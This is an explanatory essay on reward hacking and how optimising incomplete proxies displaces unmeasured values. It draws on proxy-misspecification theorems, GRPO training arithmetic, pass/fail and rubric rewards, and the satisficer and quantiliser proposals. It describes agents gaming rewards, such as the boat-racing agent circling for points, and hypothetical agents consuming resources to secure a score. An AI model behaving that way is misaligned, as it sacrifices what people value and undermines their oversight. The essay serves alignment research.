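# Do the objectives of advanced AI systems meet any condition that limits displacement?

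## What is displacement, and which conditions limit it?

Displacement is a fall in things that people value but do not measure, caused by a system that optimises the things they do measure. A school that pays its teachers by exam results may get better results but offer fewer hours of music and sport. Displacement is a concern in artificial intelligence because developers train many systems on a score that covers only part of what people care about. A system that becomes very good at raising the score may draw time, money, computing power or human attention away from the rest.

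The usual setting is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system (the agent) tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to collect more of it. A designer supplies the reward function, the rule that turns outcomes into numbers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes how OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing video game. The agent learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The points were a proxy, the measured objective that a developer optimises a system for. The true objective is what the people who set the task want overall, which here included finishing the race. Reward hacking occurs when a system raises the proxy in a way that fails to serve, or harms, the true objective.

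An attribute is any feature of the outcome that the people who set the task care about. An omitted attribute is one that does not enter the proxy. Displacement occurs when optimising the proxy makes omitted attributes fall. Suppose a coding assistant passes twice as many tests as its predecessor, but its code is just as hard to read. This is not displacement, because readability has not dropped, even though a gap has opened between measured and unmeasured quality.

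Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare writing a complete list to drafting a contract. Lawyers and economists have long held that complete contracts are unachievable in practice because nobody foresees every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Reward functions stay incomplete for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". It is still unclear how much harm this incompleteness does. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) expected it to do a lot. He considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. The system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", he wrote, and one of those variables may be something people care about.

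### A model of the incomplete list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model that lets us check when Russell's "often" becomes "always". The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. True utility, U, is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute. The human cannot write U down in full, so they give the agent a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The proxy also strictly increases with each attribute it includes.

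Two constraints limit which states are possible. The first is a feasibility constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C strictly increases with every attribute. It represents finite resources, because increasing any attribute uses more of the budget. The second is that each attribute k has a lowest possible value, b_k. The agent starts from a feasible state and moves continuously through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. The model includes no other assumptions about how the agent works.

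By Theorem 1, if the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly, which would free room under the constraint to raise a measured one. This would increase the proxy, which rises with the measured attribute and does not depend on the omitted one, so the state could not have converged to the maximum.

The theorem depends entirely on that exchange, which applies to every omitted attribute at once, however much people value it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the outcome need not be bad, since the floors may be tolerable or the measured gains may outweigh the losses. A newer model, in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), similarly has a fixed budget of effort and fewer measured than real dimensions of quality. However, its main result is that unmeasured dimensions receive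 less effort than they would under the best allocation, which can be true even if nothing has declined from its earlier level.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content on an online platform. Its designer cares about four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is their sum. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

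The paper gives neither a starting point nor floors for this example, so the numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a real platform. All floors are 0, and the platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue and engagement but much diversity and well-being. The squares add up to exactly 100, and utility is 16. The agent then raises the two measured attributes together, while the two omitted ones fall together and the whole budget stays in use.

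| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Displacement begins with the first step, when diversity and well-being start to fall, but utility rises for a long while. At the starting point, a small loss of diversity and well-being yields a gain seven times as large in revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the rate is one for one and utility peaks at 20. After that, each gain in revenue and engagement is smaller than the loss in diversity and well-being. Utility is back to its starting level by the time the measured attributes reach 7. The rate is worst in the last stretch, where the proxy gains about one per cent while the omitted attributes lose everything they had left. Someone who watched only the proxy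 would see steady improvement that gradually slows.

The related term "overoptimisation" covers only the second half of this path. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Displacement can therefore be under way, and even welcome, before overoptimisation begins.

The rise and fall is also only one possible pattern. Had the platform started at (5, 5, 5, 5), utility would have dropped at once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites earlier work that found four patterns under different conditions, including steady improvement and a decline followed by recovery. It also gives a simple case with no decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks all outputs correctly, so picking the best-scored output does no harm.

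### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 shows where the omitted attributes end up but little about how much utility is lost, which Theorem 2 addresses. Suppose that for every utility level u, however low, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is compact. Then for every u and every proxy that omits at least one attribute, a low enough floor under an omitted attribute guarantees that optimisation ends with utility at or below u. The theorem also shows that this guarantee fails without compactness.

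A set of this kind is compact if it contains its own boundary and if moving far enough in any direction always leads out of it. This means that a world changed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad.

The proof extends the exchange behind Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the states with a utility of at least u has the highest proxy value among them. If the floor permits lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state and raising a measured one, the exchange raises the proxy above that value. An agent that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum must therefore leave the states with a utility of at least u, and it stays outside them if the proxy converges to that maximum.

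The recommendation example does not show this unlimited loss, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer it as a case of Theorem 2. Squares grow again below zero, so no agent could free resources by driving well-being to −50. A smaller example by the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), works better. It has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the agent ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. If beauty can fall to −100, the agent gives up 100 units of it to raise happiness to about 4.32, a gain of only 0.07.

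Neth also gives an example in which compactness fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. The agent can therefore lower x without limit, and true utility keeps rising.

Proposition 1 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper gives a sufficient condition for compactness, which holds in the harmful case. The condition uses an attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a little more of the attribute divided by the extra resources it uses. Compactness holds if three requirements are all met. First, each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and it shrinks towards zero. Second, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute. Third, the resources needed for a further unit never fall below some fixed positive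 amount. The main assumption is diminishing returns, which is mild for most goods. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so revenue starts with seven times the sensitivity of well-being. The two are equal at the peak, and after it well-being has the higher sensitivity.

Neth raises two objections to compactness as an account of what goes wrong. The first is that it is too weak, because the theorem needs low floors and the actual floors may be high. In his example with a floor of 0, an agent starts at (2, 2) and utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are better off. The second is that it is too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit, yet an agent can surely make things much worse even if there is a limit to how bad they can get.

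He proposes a different test, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Given Theorem 1, meeting this test is enough for the agent to end below its starting point. In his example, someone who starts at (3, 3) meets the test, since utility drops from 6 to 4.25. This result seems more useful in practice because it doesn't require infinite losses, only the judgement that the world would be worse than it is now if something unmeasured fell to its minimum.

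### Conditions that block the argument

The proofs rest on a few explicit assumptions. If any one of them fails, the exchange of unmeasured for measured value is interrupted, and this gives four conditions for small displacement. None of the four guarantees small displacement on its own, and the additional requirements for each matter as much as the condition itself.

The assumption that the proxy always rises with the measured attributes fails under saturation, when the proxy stops rising beyond a level the agent can reach. If the proxy in the recommendation example is capped at 10, an agent on the path in the table gains nothing by going beyond (5, 5, 5, 5). The effect depends on the level of the cap. With a cap of 14, the agent continues until utility has fallen back to 16, and a cap of 15 changes nothing because the proxy cannot exceed 14.1. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*,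 a post on the AI Alignment Forum, raises a similar doubt about Russell's claim. Extreme values are likely when the agent maximises something, but this may not hold when a variable need only reach some plausible value.

Saturation has a weakness even where the cap is well placed. Every state in which the proxy reaches its cap earns the same reward, including (5, 5, 0, 0), where utility is only 10, so the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer a better state. One must also assume that the agent does not use up or destroy what brings it no reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make a similar assumption elsewhere in their paper, where they consider "efficient" agents that lower an omitted attribute only to raise a measured one.

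Resource dimensionality is the number of separate channels through which pursuing the proxy can harm omitted attributes. When it is low, a designer may not need to name every attribute that could be harmed. The recommendation example has one channel, the shared budget of 100. A rule that lets revenue and engagement use at most 50 of it stops the agent at (5, 5, 5, 5), and the designer never has to measure diversity or well-being. The same rule would work with two hundred omitted attributes instead of two.

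Limiting or penalizing the use of channels helps only if the designer knows the channels, can measure their use, and sets the limits or penalties about right. The agent must also have no other way to raise its score at the expense of attributes the score omits. If the recommender could raise clicks by provoking quarrels, well-being would suffer even if the quarrels took little screen space. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the extreme case, in which the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, each gain in the score is then a gain in true utility.

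Adding attributes to a proxy does not remove the need to weight them correctly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the attribute model to proxies that include everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant agent is trained on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both still reach their maximum where satisfaction has been sacrificed completely for volume. They prove that, in general, a proxy of this kind can hold utility down to a given level exactly when some efficient state has utility that low. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise unless another falls. In the recommendation example, if revenue and engagement get ten times the weight of the other two attributes, utility ends at 15.5, below the starting 16,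 even though the proxy includes all four.

Complementarity limits displacement because neglecting an omitted attribute no longer frees resources. An omitted attribute is complementary if it helps to produce the measured one, so neglecting it lowers the score. For example, an unhappy community might leave the platform, which would then lose advertising revenue. Suppose that in the worked example the measured attributes can never exceed twice the omitted ones. The agent then stops with the omitted attributes at about 3.2 and utility at 19. The omitted attributes, diversity and well-being, started at 7, so displacement has occurred, but the platform is better off than at the start.

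How much the link limits displacement depends on its strength. If measured attributes can reach ten times the omitted ones, the agent continues until utility is 15.5. An optimiser has reason to preserve an unmeasured good only while more of it raises the score, and people may want much more than that. The link must also take effect within the period the reward covers. A community that leaves after a year offers no protection when the reward counts this week's clicks. A correlation between measured and unmeasured quality in past data is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because it may reflect how people used to work rather than any dependence of measured quality on unmeasured quality.

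An agent with narrow reach can push omitted attributes down only a little. In the model this means high floors, if we read a floor as the lowest level to which this particular agent can bring an attribute. If the floors for diversity and well-being rise from 0 to 4, the recommender ends with a utility of 19.7. Any floor above 1 leaves the platform better off than at the start. Neth noticed this condition in Theorem 2, and it limits displacement even where the reward never levels off and every other condition fails.

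This condition must hold for every important attribute, because a low floor on just one is enough for a large loss. Reach also depends on both the agent and its surroundings. Ten thousand copies of an agent may together do a great deal of damage even if each can do only a little, and a new tool or permission can quickly lower a floor.

The fifth condition, light-tailed error, comes from a different model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies selection among noisy scores, where each score is the true value of an output plus an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability of a large overestimate falls at least exponentially with its size, so that extreme scores still mostly reflect true value. With a heavy-tailed error, a very high score is more likely to come from one very large error. The reassuring result for light tails requires the error to be independent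 of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this requirement.

That model has no shared resources or floors, so a light-tailed error does not stop a recommender from consuming a community's attention. Failure in the model is also different, because expected true value in the heavy-tailed limit returns to its level without selection, and the basic result does not imply that it falls lower. Evidence about an error's tails therefore cannot replace evidence about the other four conditions.

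### What follows if every condition fails

An objective that meets none of the five conditions lacks five possible protections, but disaster does not necessarily follow. Each condition is sufficient to limit displacement when its extra assumptions hold, though nobody has shown that any of them is necessary. People can also stop the agent or change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that well-chosen updates to the objective can keep utility rising, but only under strong assumptions.

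Time also matters because, as Neth stresses, Theorem 1 describes the long run and gives no rate at which the agent gets there. In the worked example, the agent could push the proxy from 2 to almost 14 before people were worse off than at the start, so a training run that ended at 10 would have left them much better off. How far a real system is along such a path is an empirical question that the theorems don't settle.

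Cross and colleagues also distinguish what can happen from what is likely. In one of their models, they prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every standard of accuracy short of perfection. They construct it by adding a thin spike to the true utility function at the worst possible state. They say that such a function is not particularly natural. Their paper gives no account of which proxies training tends to produce, which they say would be needed to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

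Finally, the outcome depends on the agent's capabilities. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most examples of reward hacking in the earlier literature are benign and that designers can typically repair the objective. But they argue that pursuing a fixed objective that rewards outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, because avoiding catastrophe would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable results from the same flawed objective.

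## What are advanced AI systems rewarded for, and does the reward level off?

The models of displacement described so far have one agent with one objective. For a language model that works as a coding agent, "objective" can refer to three things. The training reward is the number that the developer's software assigns to each attempt during reinforcement learning. The instruction is what a user types when using the finished model. The learned goal is whatever the model pursues as a result of its training. Nobody writes the learned goal down, and it may not match either the reward or the instruction.

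The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model from the company Cursor, shows how much a model's reward can differ from its instructions. Cursor rewards the model for correct, succinct code that follows good engineering practice. It also rewards coding style and communication, and penalizes effort. Users' instructions are much less detailed. In Cursor's benchmark, drawn from its engineers' real coding sessions, the median task description is 390 characters long. One instruction is to find the bug that makes a program show an error message even though its second and third attempts succeeded.

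Among the conditions for small displacement, saturation and light-tailed error are properties of a score, so they mainly concern the training reward, though they also concern the instruction if it sets a measurable target. Complementarity depends on how people and machines produce the measured result, and it may hold in training tasks but fail in real work. Resource dimensionality and narrow reach, which doesn't depend on the objective, matter most once the agent is in use, because training usually takes place in isolated containers that hold little of value.

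A training reward that levels off therefore protects people only indirectly. During training, it removes the incentive to keep increasing the measured attribute. The finished model will stop increasing that attribute at the same point only if it has learned to stop where the reward levels off.

### Four types of objective

The simplest type of reward is a pass/fail test. *CodeMidas* (2026) turns existing software into training tasks, each with a hidden verifier, a program that runs the agent's finished code and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also trains coding agents with a pass/fail reward. The agents may inspect a repository, change code, install software and run tests over many steps, but they receive a single 0 or 1 at the end.

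Many tasks have no such test. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using rules or test cases for tasks whose results are easy to verify. For other tasks, a model scores the results using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

An uncapped metric, such as speed or profit, has no level at which further gains stop counting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives an example. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting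 code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up.

The 52x result shows that a model given an uncapped instruction can push a metric far beyond what a skilled person would reach in a working day. It is not evidence that Anthropic trains models on an uncapped reward, because the test evaluates finished models.

Whether such a metric levels off also depends on how one expresses it. A 3x speed-up removes 67 per cent of the running time, and a 52x speed-up removes 98 per cent. Doubling the speed again would save only about another 1 per cent of the original time. A reward for time saved would therefore level off, while a reward for the multiple would keep rising for the same work.

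Developers always want higher benchmark scores, but the score on any single benchmark cannot exceed 100 per cent. Anthropic notes that scores on many benchmarks level off below that because some of the questions contain errors. Developers then switch to harder tests. Cursor, for example, regularly updates its benchmark to keep it hard for its models, and tasks in the third version involve changes to more than twice as many files and lines of code as those in the first.

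Long-running duties have no natural end. Cursor lists monitoring long-running jobs among the common uses of its model, though this is an instruction, not a training reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine a larger case, an agent that maintains an energy grid's management software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests.

### Does a passed test end the incentive?

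A pass/fail test seems to be the clearest case of a reward that levels off, because code that already passes gets no extra reward for being better. However, the agent has to act before it knows the result. CodeMidas keeps the verifier outside the agent's environment until grading, so the agent can only estimate whether its solution will pass.

This uncertainty matters for an agent that maximises expected reward, as Marklund and colleagues' agent does. For each plan, the agent multiplies the reward of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the plan with the highest total. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, this total is the probability of passing. The reward levels off at 1, but the agent can nearly always make a pass a little more likely.

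In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. The AI could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it would have a reason to keep counting, checking and acquiring resources after it had made the last one.

The recommendation platform from the worked example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the agent earns 1 if measured revenue and engagement add up to at least 10, and 0 otherwise. With perfect measurement, this works like the earlier cap of 10, and the agent can stop at the utility peak of 20. Now suppose the measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Aiming for 10 gives only a 50 per cent chance of passing. Aiming for 12 raises that to 97.7 per cent and still leaves utility at 19.5. But an agent that maximises only the probability of passing goes to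 14.1, where diversity and well-being are zero. Between 14 and 14.1, it gives up what remains of both to raise its chance of passing by about 14 in a million.

One reply is to penalize the agent for effort. If it loses 0.05 of reward for each unit it raises the proxy, it stops at about 12, because beyond that point each unit raises the chance of passing by less than 0.05. Developers already use such penalties, mainly to control how long their models work. DeepSeek trains its models' different reasoning modes with different length penalties. Cursor's penalty increases with the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), tool calls and turns the agent uses.

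Cursor's penalty on effort is weakened as a guard against excessive certainty because each additional unit of effort adds less to the penalty. The formula is ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)), where x is a weighted total of effort and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty therefore rises at a rate of (1 + kx)^(−q) per unit of effort, which falls as x grows. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the rate is 1 at the start of a task and only 0.1 after 99 units. Cursor chose this shape so that the model would be quick on easy requests and think longer on hard ones, but it means that one more check adds the least penalty in the longest tasks. The penalty also covers only the agent's own effort, not anything else the agent might use up.

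Another reply is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold, such as a 95 per cent chance of passing. Bostrom objected that the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose, and an extreme plan may meet it as easily as a modest one. The researcher Stuart Armstrong added that building a maximiser can be an acceptable plan for a satisficer.

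In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise design called a quantiliser. It takes the actions that an ordinary, trusted process would propose and picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of them, such as the top tenth. With that fraction, no harmful action can be more than ten times as likely as it was under the ordinary process. This guarantee is useful only if the ordinary process very rarely proposes anything disastrous.

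The certainty argument also assumes that the agent calculates and maximises a probability. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scored better than the alternatives the model tried, which doesn't directly produce such an agent. If almost every attempt passes, extra certainty rarely changes a score, so training has little opportunity to reward it. How strongly training still favours extra certainty depends on the algorithm.

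### How GRPO turns scores into training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an algorithm that evaluates each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, call it the de facto standard for training language models to reason. DeepSeek used it to train the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4.

The model makes a group of attempts at one task, often 8 or 16, and a verifier scores them. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the text of attempts with a negative advantage.

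The table shows the advantage of the best attempt in various groups of eight, with and without the division.

| Scores in the group | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0, one at 1 | 2.65 | 0.875 |
| Seven at 0.98, one at 1.00 | 2.65 | 0.0175 |
| Four at 0, four at 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| One at 0, seven at 1 | 0.38 | 0.125 |
| All equal | 0 | 0 |

With seven attempts at 0 and one at 1, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the successful attempt gets 0.875 / 0.331 = 2.65. With seven at 0.98 and one at 1.00, the best attempt is only 0.0175 above the average, but the standard deviation is also smaller, at 0.0066, so it also gets 2.65. Du and colleagues add one millionth to the standard deviation so that the formula still works when all scores tie, but this is too small to change either result.

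A reward that flattens gradually therefore doesn't saturate under GRPO. If one attempt scores even slightly higher than seven equal ones, it gets the same advantage as the first success on an unsolved problem. The training signal disappears only when all scores are exactly equal. Pass/fail tests produce such ties once every attempt passes, but a small additional term for length or style breaks them. According to its report, Cursor dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation because small differences in behaviour otherwise get "massively upweighted" when all attempts are equally correct.

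An advantage of 2.65 overstates the total effect, because only one attempt in eight receives it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the size of the whole update for pass/fail rewards. If k of G attempts are correct, the update equals the standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G, times the difference between the average directions that correct and incorrect attempts give to the update. The first factor is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for an even split. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says the formula "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided", which is true of single attempts but not of this factor. Without the division by the standard deviation, the factors would be 0.11 and 0.25, so the division narrows the relative gap between the two tasks but does not reverse it.

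Their results also let us estimate how strongly GRPO rewards certainty. If each attempt passes with probability p, all G attempts tie with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. When p is 0.99 and G is 8, 92 per cent of groups tie and contribute nothing to training. In the simplest version of Bay and Yearick's model, where a single parameter controls the probability of passing, the average push at a 99 per cent success rate is about one eighteenth of the push at 50 per cent. Without the division, it is about one twenty-fifth. The training incentive for greater certainty therefore shrinks quickly, but it reaches zero only when success is certain. This suggests that pass/fail training supports Bostrom's argument much less strongly than an ideal maximiser would.

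Developers disagree about whether to keep the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a variant without it, Dr. GRPO, on the grounds that the division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also drops it, because it gives similar advantages to a group of answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1 and a group scored 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, even though the first group differs much more in quality. In the paper's comparison, training without the division improved faster and reached higher peak rewards. But Du and colleagues keep the division, as does *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University.

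Experiments have not settled which choice produces better models:

- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares four variants on school-level maths problems at a scale of one billion parameters. Their average accuracy ranges only from 0.497 to 0.537, while two runs of the same variant differ by up to 0.018.
- Ge and Liang find that dividing by the standard deviation helps at 1.5 billion parameters, but that the schemes are statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion.
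- *GDPO* (2026) reports a clear failure without the division. A small model trained on rewards for both correctness and format produced correctly formatted output 0 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent under standard GRPO.

These comparisons measure performance on the rewarded tasks, so they help explain why developers differ but don't show what happens to omitted attributes. The arithmetic matters more for saturation. Without the division, a small gain counts as small again, so a reward that flattens can work almost as well as one that is capped.

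Xiaomi's approach, by contrast, moves away from a reward that levels off. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes comparing the solutions within a group instead of giving the same reward to every solution that passes the tests. A passing solution can therefore still earn more reward by ranking above other passing solutions. The comparison considers the quality of the problem-solving and favours efficient solutions, so the proxy includes attributes that a test would omit. Grading accounts for 12.7 per cent of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger of Xiaomi's two models.

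### The supply of tasks

Even if the reward levels off on every task, training can continue because developers choose which tasks the model sees. DAPO reports that the number of problems the model solved on every attempt kept growing during training. These problems contributed nothing to learning, so each batch contained fewer and fewer useful ones. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems, 44 per cent of groups of eight attempts would tie, meaning that every attempt at the problem would earn the same reward.

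DAPO addressed this with dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing problems and discards any that the model always or never solves, until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. Adding this step to the paper's other changes raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

Similar methods are common in 2026. Xiaomi filters out groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. *LiteResearcher* (2026), a system for training research agents, tests the model on each question eight times before every training stage and keeps only the questions it answers correctly one to seven times. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on difficult problems.

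Developers also create new tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) turns pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) into coding tasks and selects a sample that covers different levels of difficulty. Cursor shifts its training towards harder examples in later stages. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) states that effective training needs tasks close to the limit of what the model can do.

Filtering doesn't always help. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling required considerably more computation and held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. But developers can still move a model on to harder tasks without dynamic sampling.

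Rewarding a model on a growing supply of tasks is different from rewarding it on an uncapped metric. The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem keeps increasing one measured quantity in a single world. A coding model that keeps moving on to harder tasks becomes more capable, which may widen its reach. But the reward for each task is still capped at the reward for passing, so new tasks don't necessarily make the model optimize harder on any one of them.

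Filtering may nevertheless weaken restraint on easy tasks. Suppose a model learns on hard tasks that spending more time and running more checks raises its reward, and then does the same on easy ones. If the developer has discarded the easy tasks, training cannot correct the habit there. An effort penalty would discourage it, but only if the developer kept some solved tasks in training. The arithmetic shows that this could happen, but experiments would have to measure how large the effect is in practice.

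### Long horizons and stopping

A reward can level off even when the task is long. Du and colleagues' agents work through many steps but receive a single pass-or-fail reward. Longer tasks do give an agent more opportunity to use resources to become more certain of success before it learns the result. They are also becoming more common. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks two years later.

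Ongoing duties weaken saturation much more. Suppose an agent runs an energy grid and earns its reward only if a whole year passes without an outage. If each day has a 0.999 probability of being free of outages, the chance of a perfect year is 69 per cent. A precaution that raises the daily probability to 0.9999 increases that chance to 96 per cent, a gain of 27 percentage points. In a one-day task, the same precaution would add less than a tenth of a point. The reward has a clear maximum, but the agent can't secure it until the year is over. Until then, it has a strong incentive to take further precautions, including some that use up things people value.

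A developer could divide the duty into days and reward each one separately. This would restore an early stopping point, but the agent would have no incentive to avoid problems that appear only later.

Evidence on whether agents stop once they have finished is indirect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that a small model trained with GRPO kept producing longer answers even after its reward began to rise more slowly. The paper traces part of this growth to a flaw in the formula, so the model trying to be more certain can't explain all of it. GRPO divides by the length of each answer, which gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Removing this division, along with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, slowed the growth in answer length and made wrong answers much shorter.

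Cursor reports that its effort penalty taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once. It also had to penalise the model for doing too little, because it created to-do items and left them unfinished. These findings suggest that developers can influence how much work a model does within an attempt. They are weaker evidence about what an agent does when it has completed its task and still has time, money and permissions. Testing that would require giving agents spare resources and recording how much they use between finishing the work and handing it over.

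## Do rewards built from many written criteria level off in time?

A pass/fail test gives no more reward once an agent meets a single standard. A rubric also has a maximum score, but an answer must meet every criterion to earn it. Saturation therefore limits displacement under a rubric only if the agent can reach the maximum score and still have resources left for whatever the rubric omits.

### From verdicts to a score

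Each criterion k in a rubric has a weight w_k. A verifier, usually another language model, reads the answer and returns a verdict g_k, which is 1 if the answer has the feature that the criterion describes and 0 if it does not. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable features have negative ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the company Scale AI, calculate the reward as

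R = [Σ w_k g_k (desirable features) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (undesirable features)] / Σ |w_k| (all features)

An answer earns a criterion's weight by including a desirable feature or leaving out an undesirable one. The score is the earned weight divided by the total weight, so it stays between 0 and 1.

*Rubrics as Rewards*, an earlier Scale AI paper (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses typical weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which it phrases positively ("avoids misinformation"). Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, for a total weight of 2.9. An answer that misses only the optional criterion scores 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90. An answer that misses only the essential one, perhaps the advice to call an ambulance, still scores 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66.

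Gunjal and colleagues point out that a rubric with a single criterion is a pass/fail test. Their own rubrics have 7 to 20 criteria per question, and the expert-written ones in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) have 10 to 40.

### More criteria can leave less slack

Each criterion uses resources, so a longer list can remove the slack, meaning the resources that remain once the reward has reached its maximum, even though it omits fewer attributes and so seems safer. The recommendation platform from the first section shows how this can happen. It has four attributes whose squares add up to at most 100, and true utility is the sum of the attributes. Suppose each criterion rewards increases in one attribute up to level 6 and none beyond that.

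With criteria for revenue and engagement, the agent reaches the top score at (6, 6), which uses 72 of the budget and leaves 28. If diversity and well-being share the remainder equally, each reaches 3.7 and utility is 19.5. If a criterion for diversity is added, the agent can never reach the top score, because three attributes at level 6 would need 108. It scores highest by raising all three to about 5.8 and letting well-being fall to zero. Utility is then only 17.3, even though the proxy now omits one attribute instead of two. The score is 96 per cent of its maximum, so a developer might think that the reward had almost levelled off.

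Slack can go to the omitted attributes, but the reward doesn't direct it there. With two criteria, the state (6, 6, 0, 0) also gets full marks, and its utility is only 12. The third criterion therefore lowers the best outcome from 19.5 to 17.3 but raises the worst outcome among top-scoring states from 12 to 17.3. Whether it helps depends on how the agent uses resources that can't raise its reward.

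The level each criterion requires matters as much as the number of criteria. If the three criteria add reward only up to level 5, they use 75 and leave 25, just enough for well-being to reach 5 as well, so utility can reach its peak of 20. A developer who adds criteria can keep some slack by making each one less demanding.

If each criterion is graded pass or fail and earns no reward below level 6, the agent can satisfy only two of the three. An agent that knows the threshold has no use for its remaining 28 units of resources, and its reward levels off at two thirds of the maximum. But if the verifier sometimes passes an attribute at level 5.3, the agent gains by using those 28 units on the third attribute and has nothing left over. Lenient or unpredictable grading can therefore remove the point at which more resources stop being useful.

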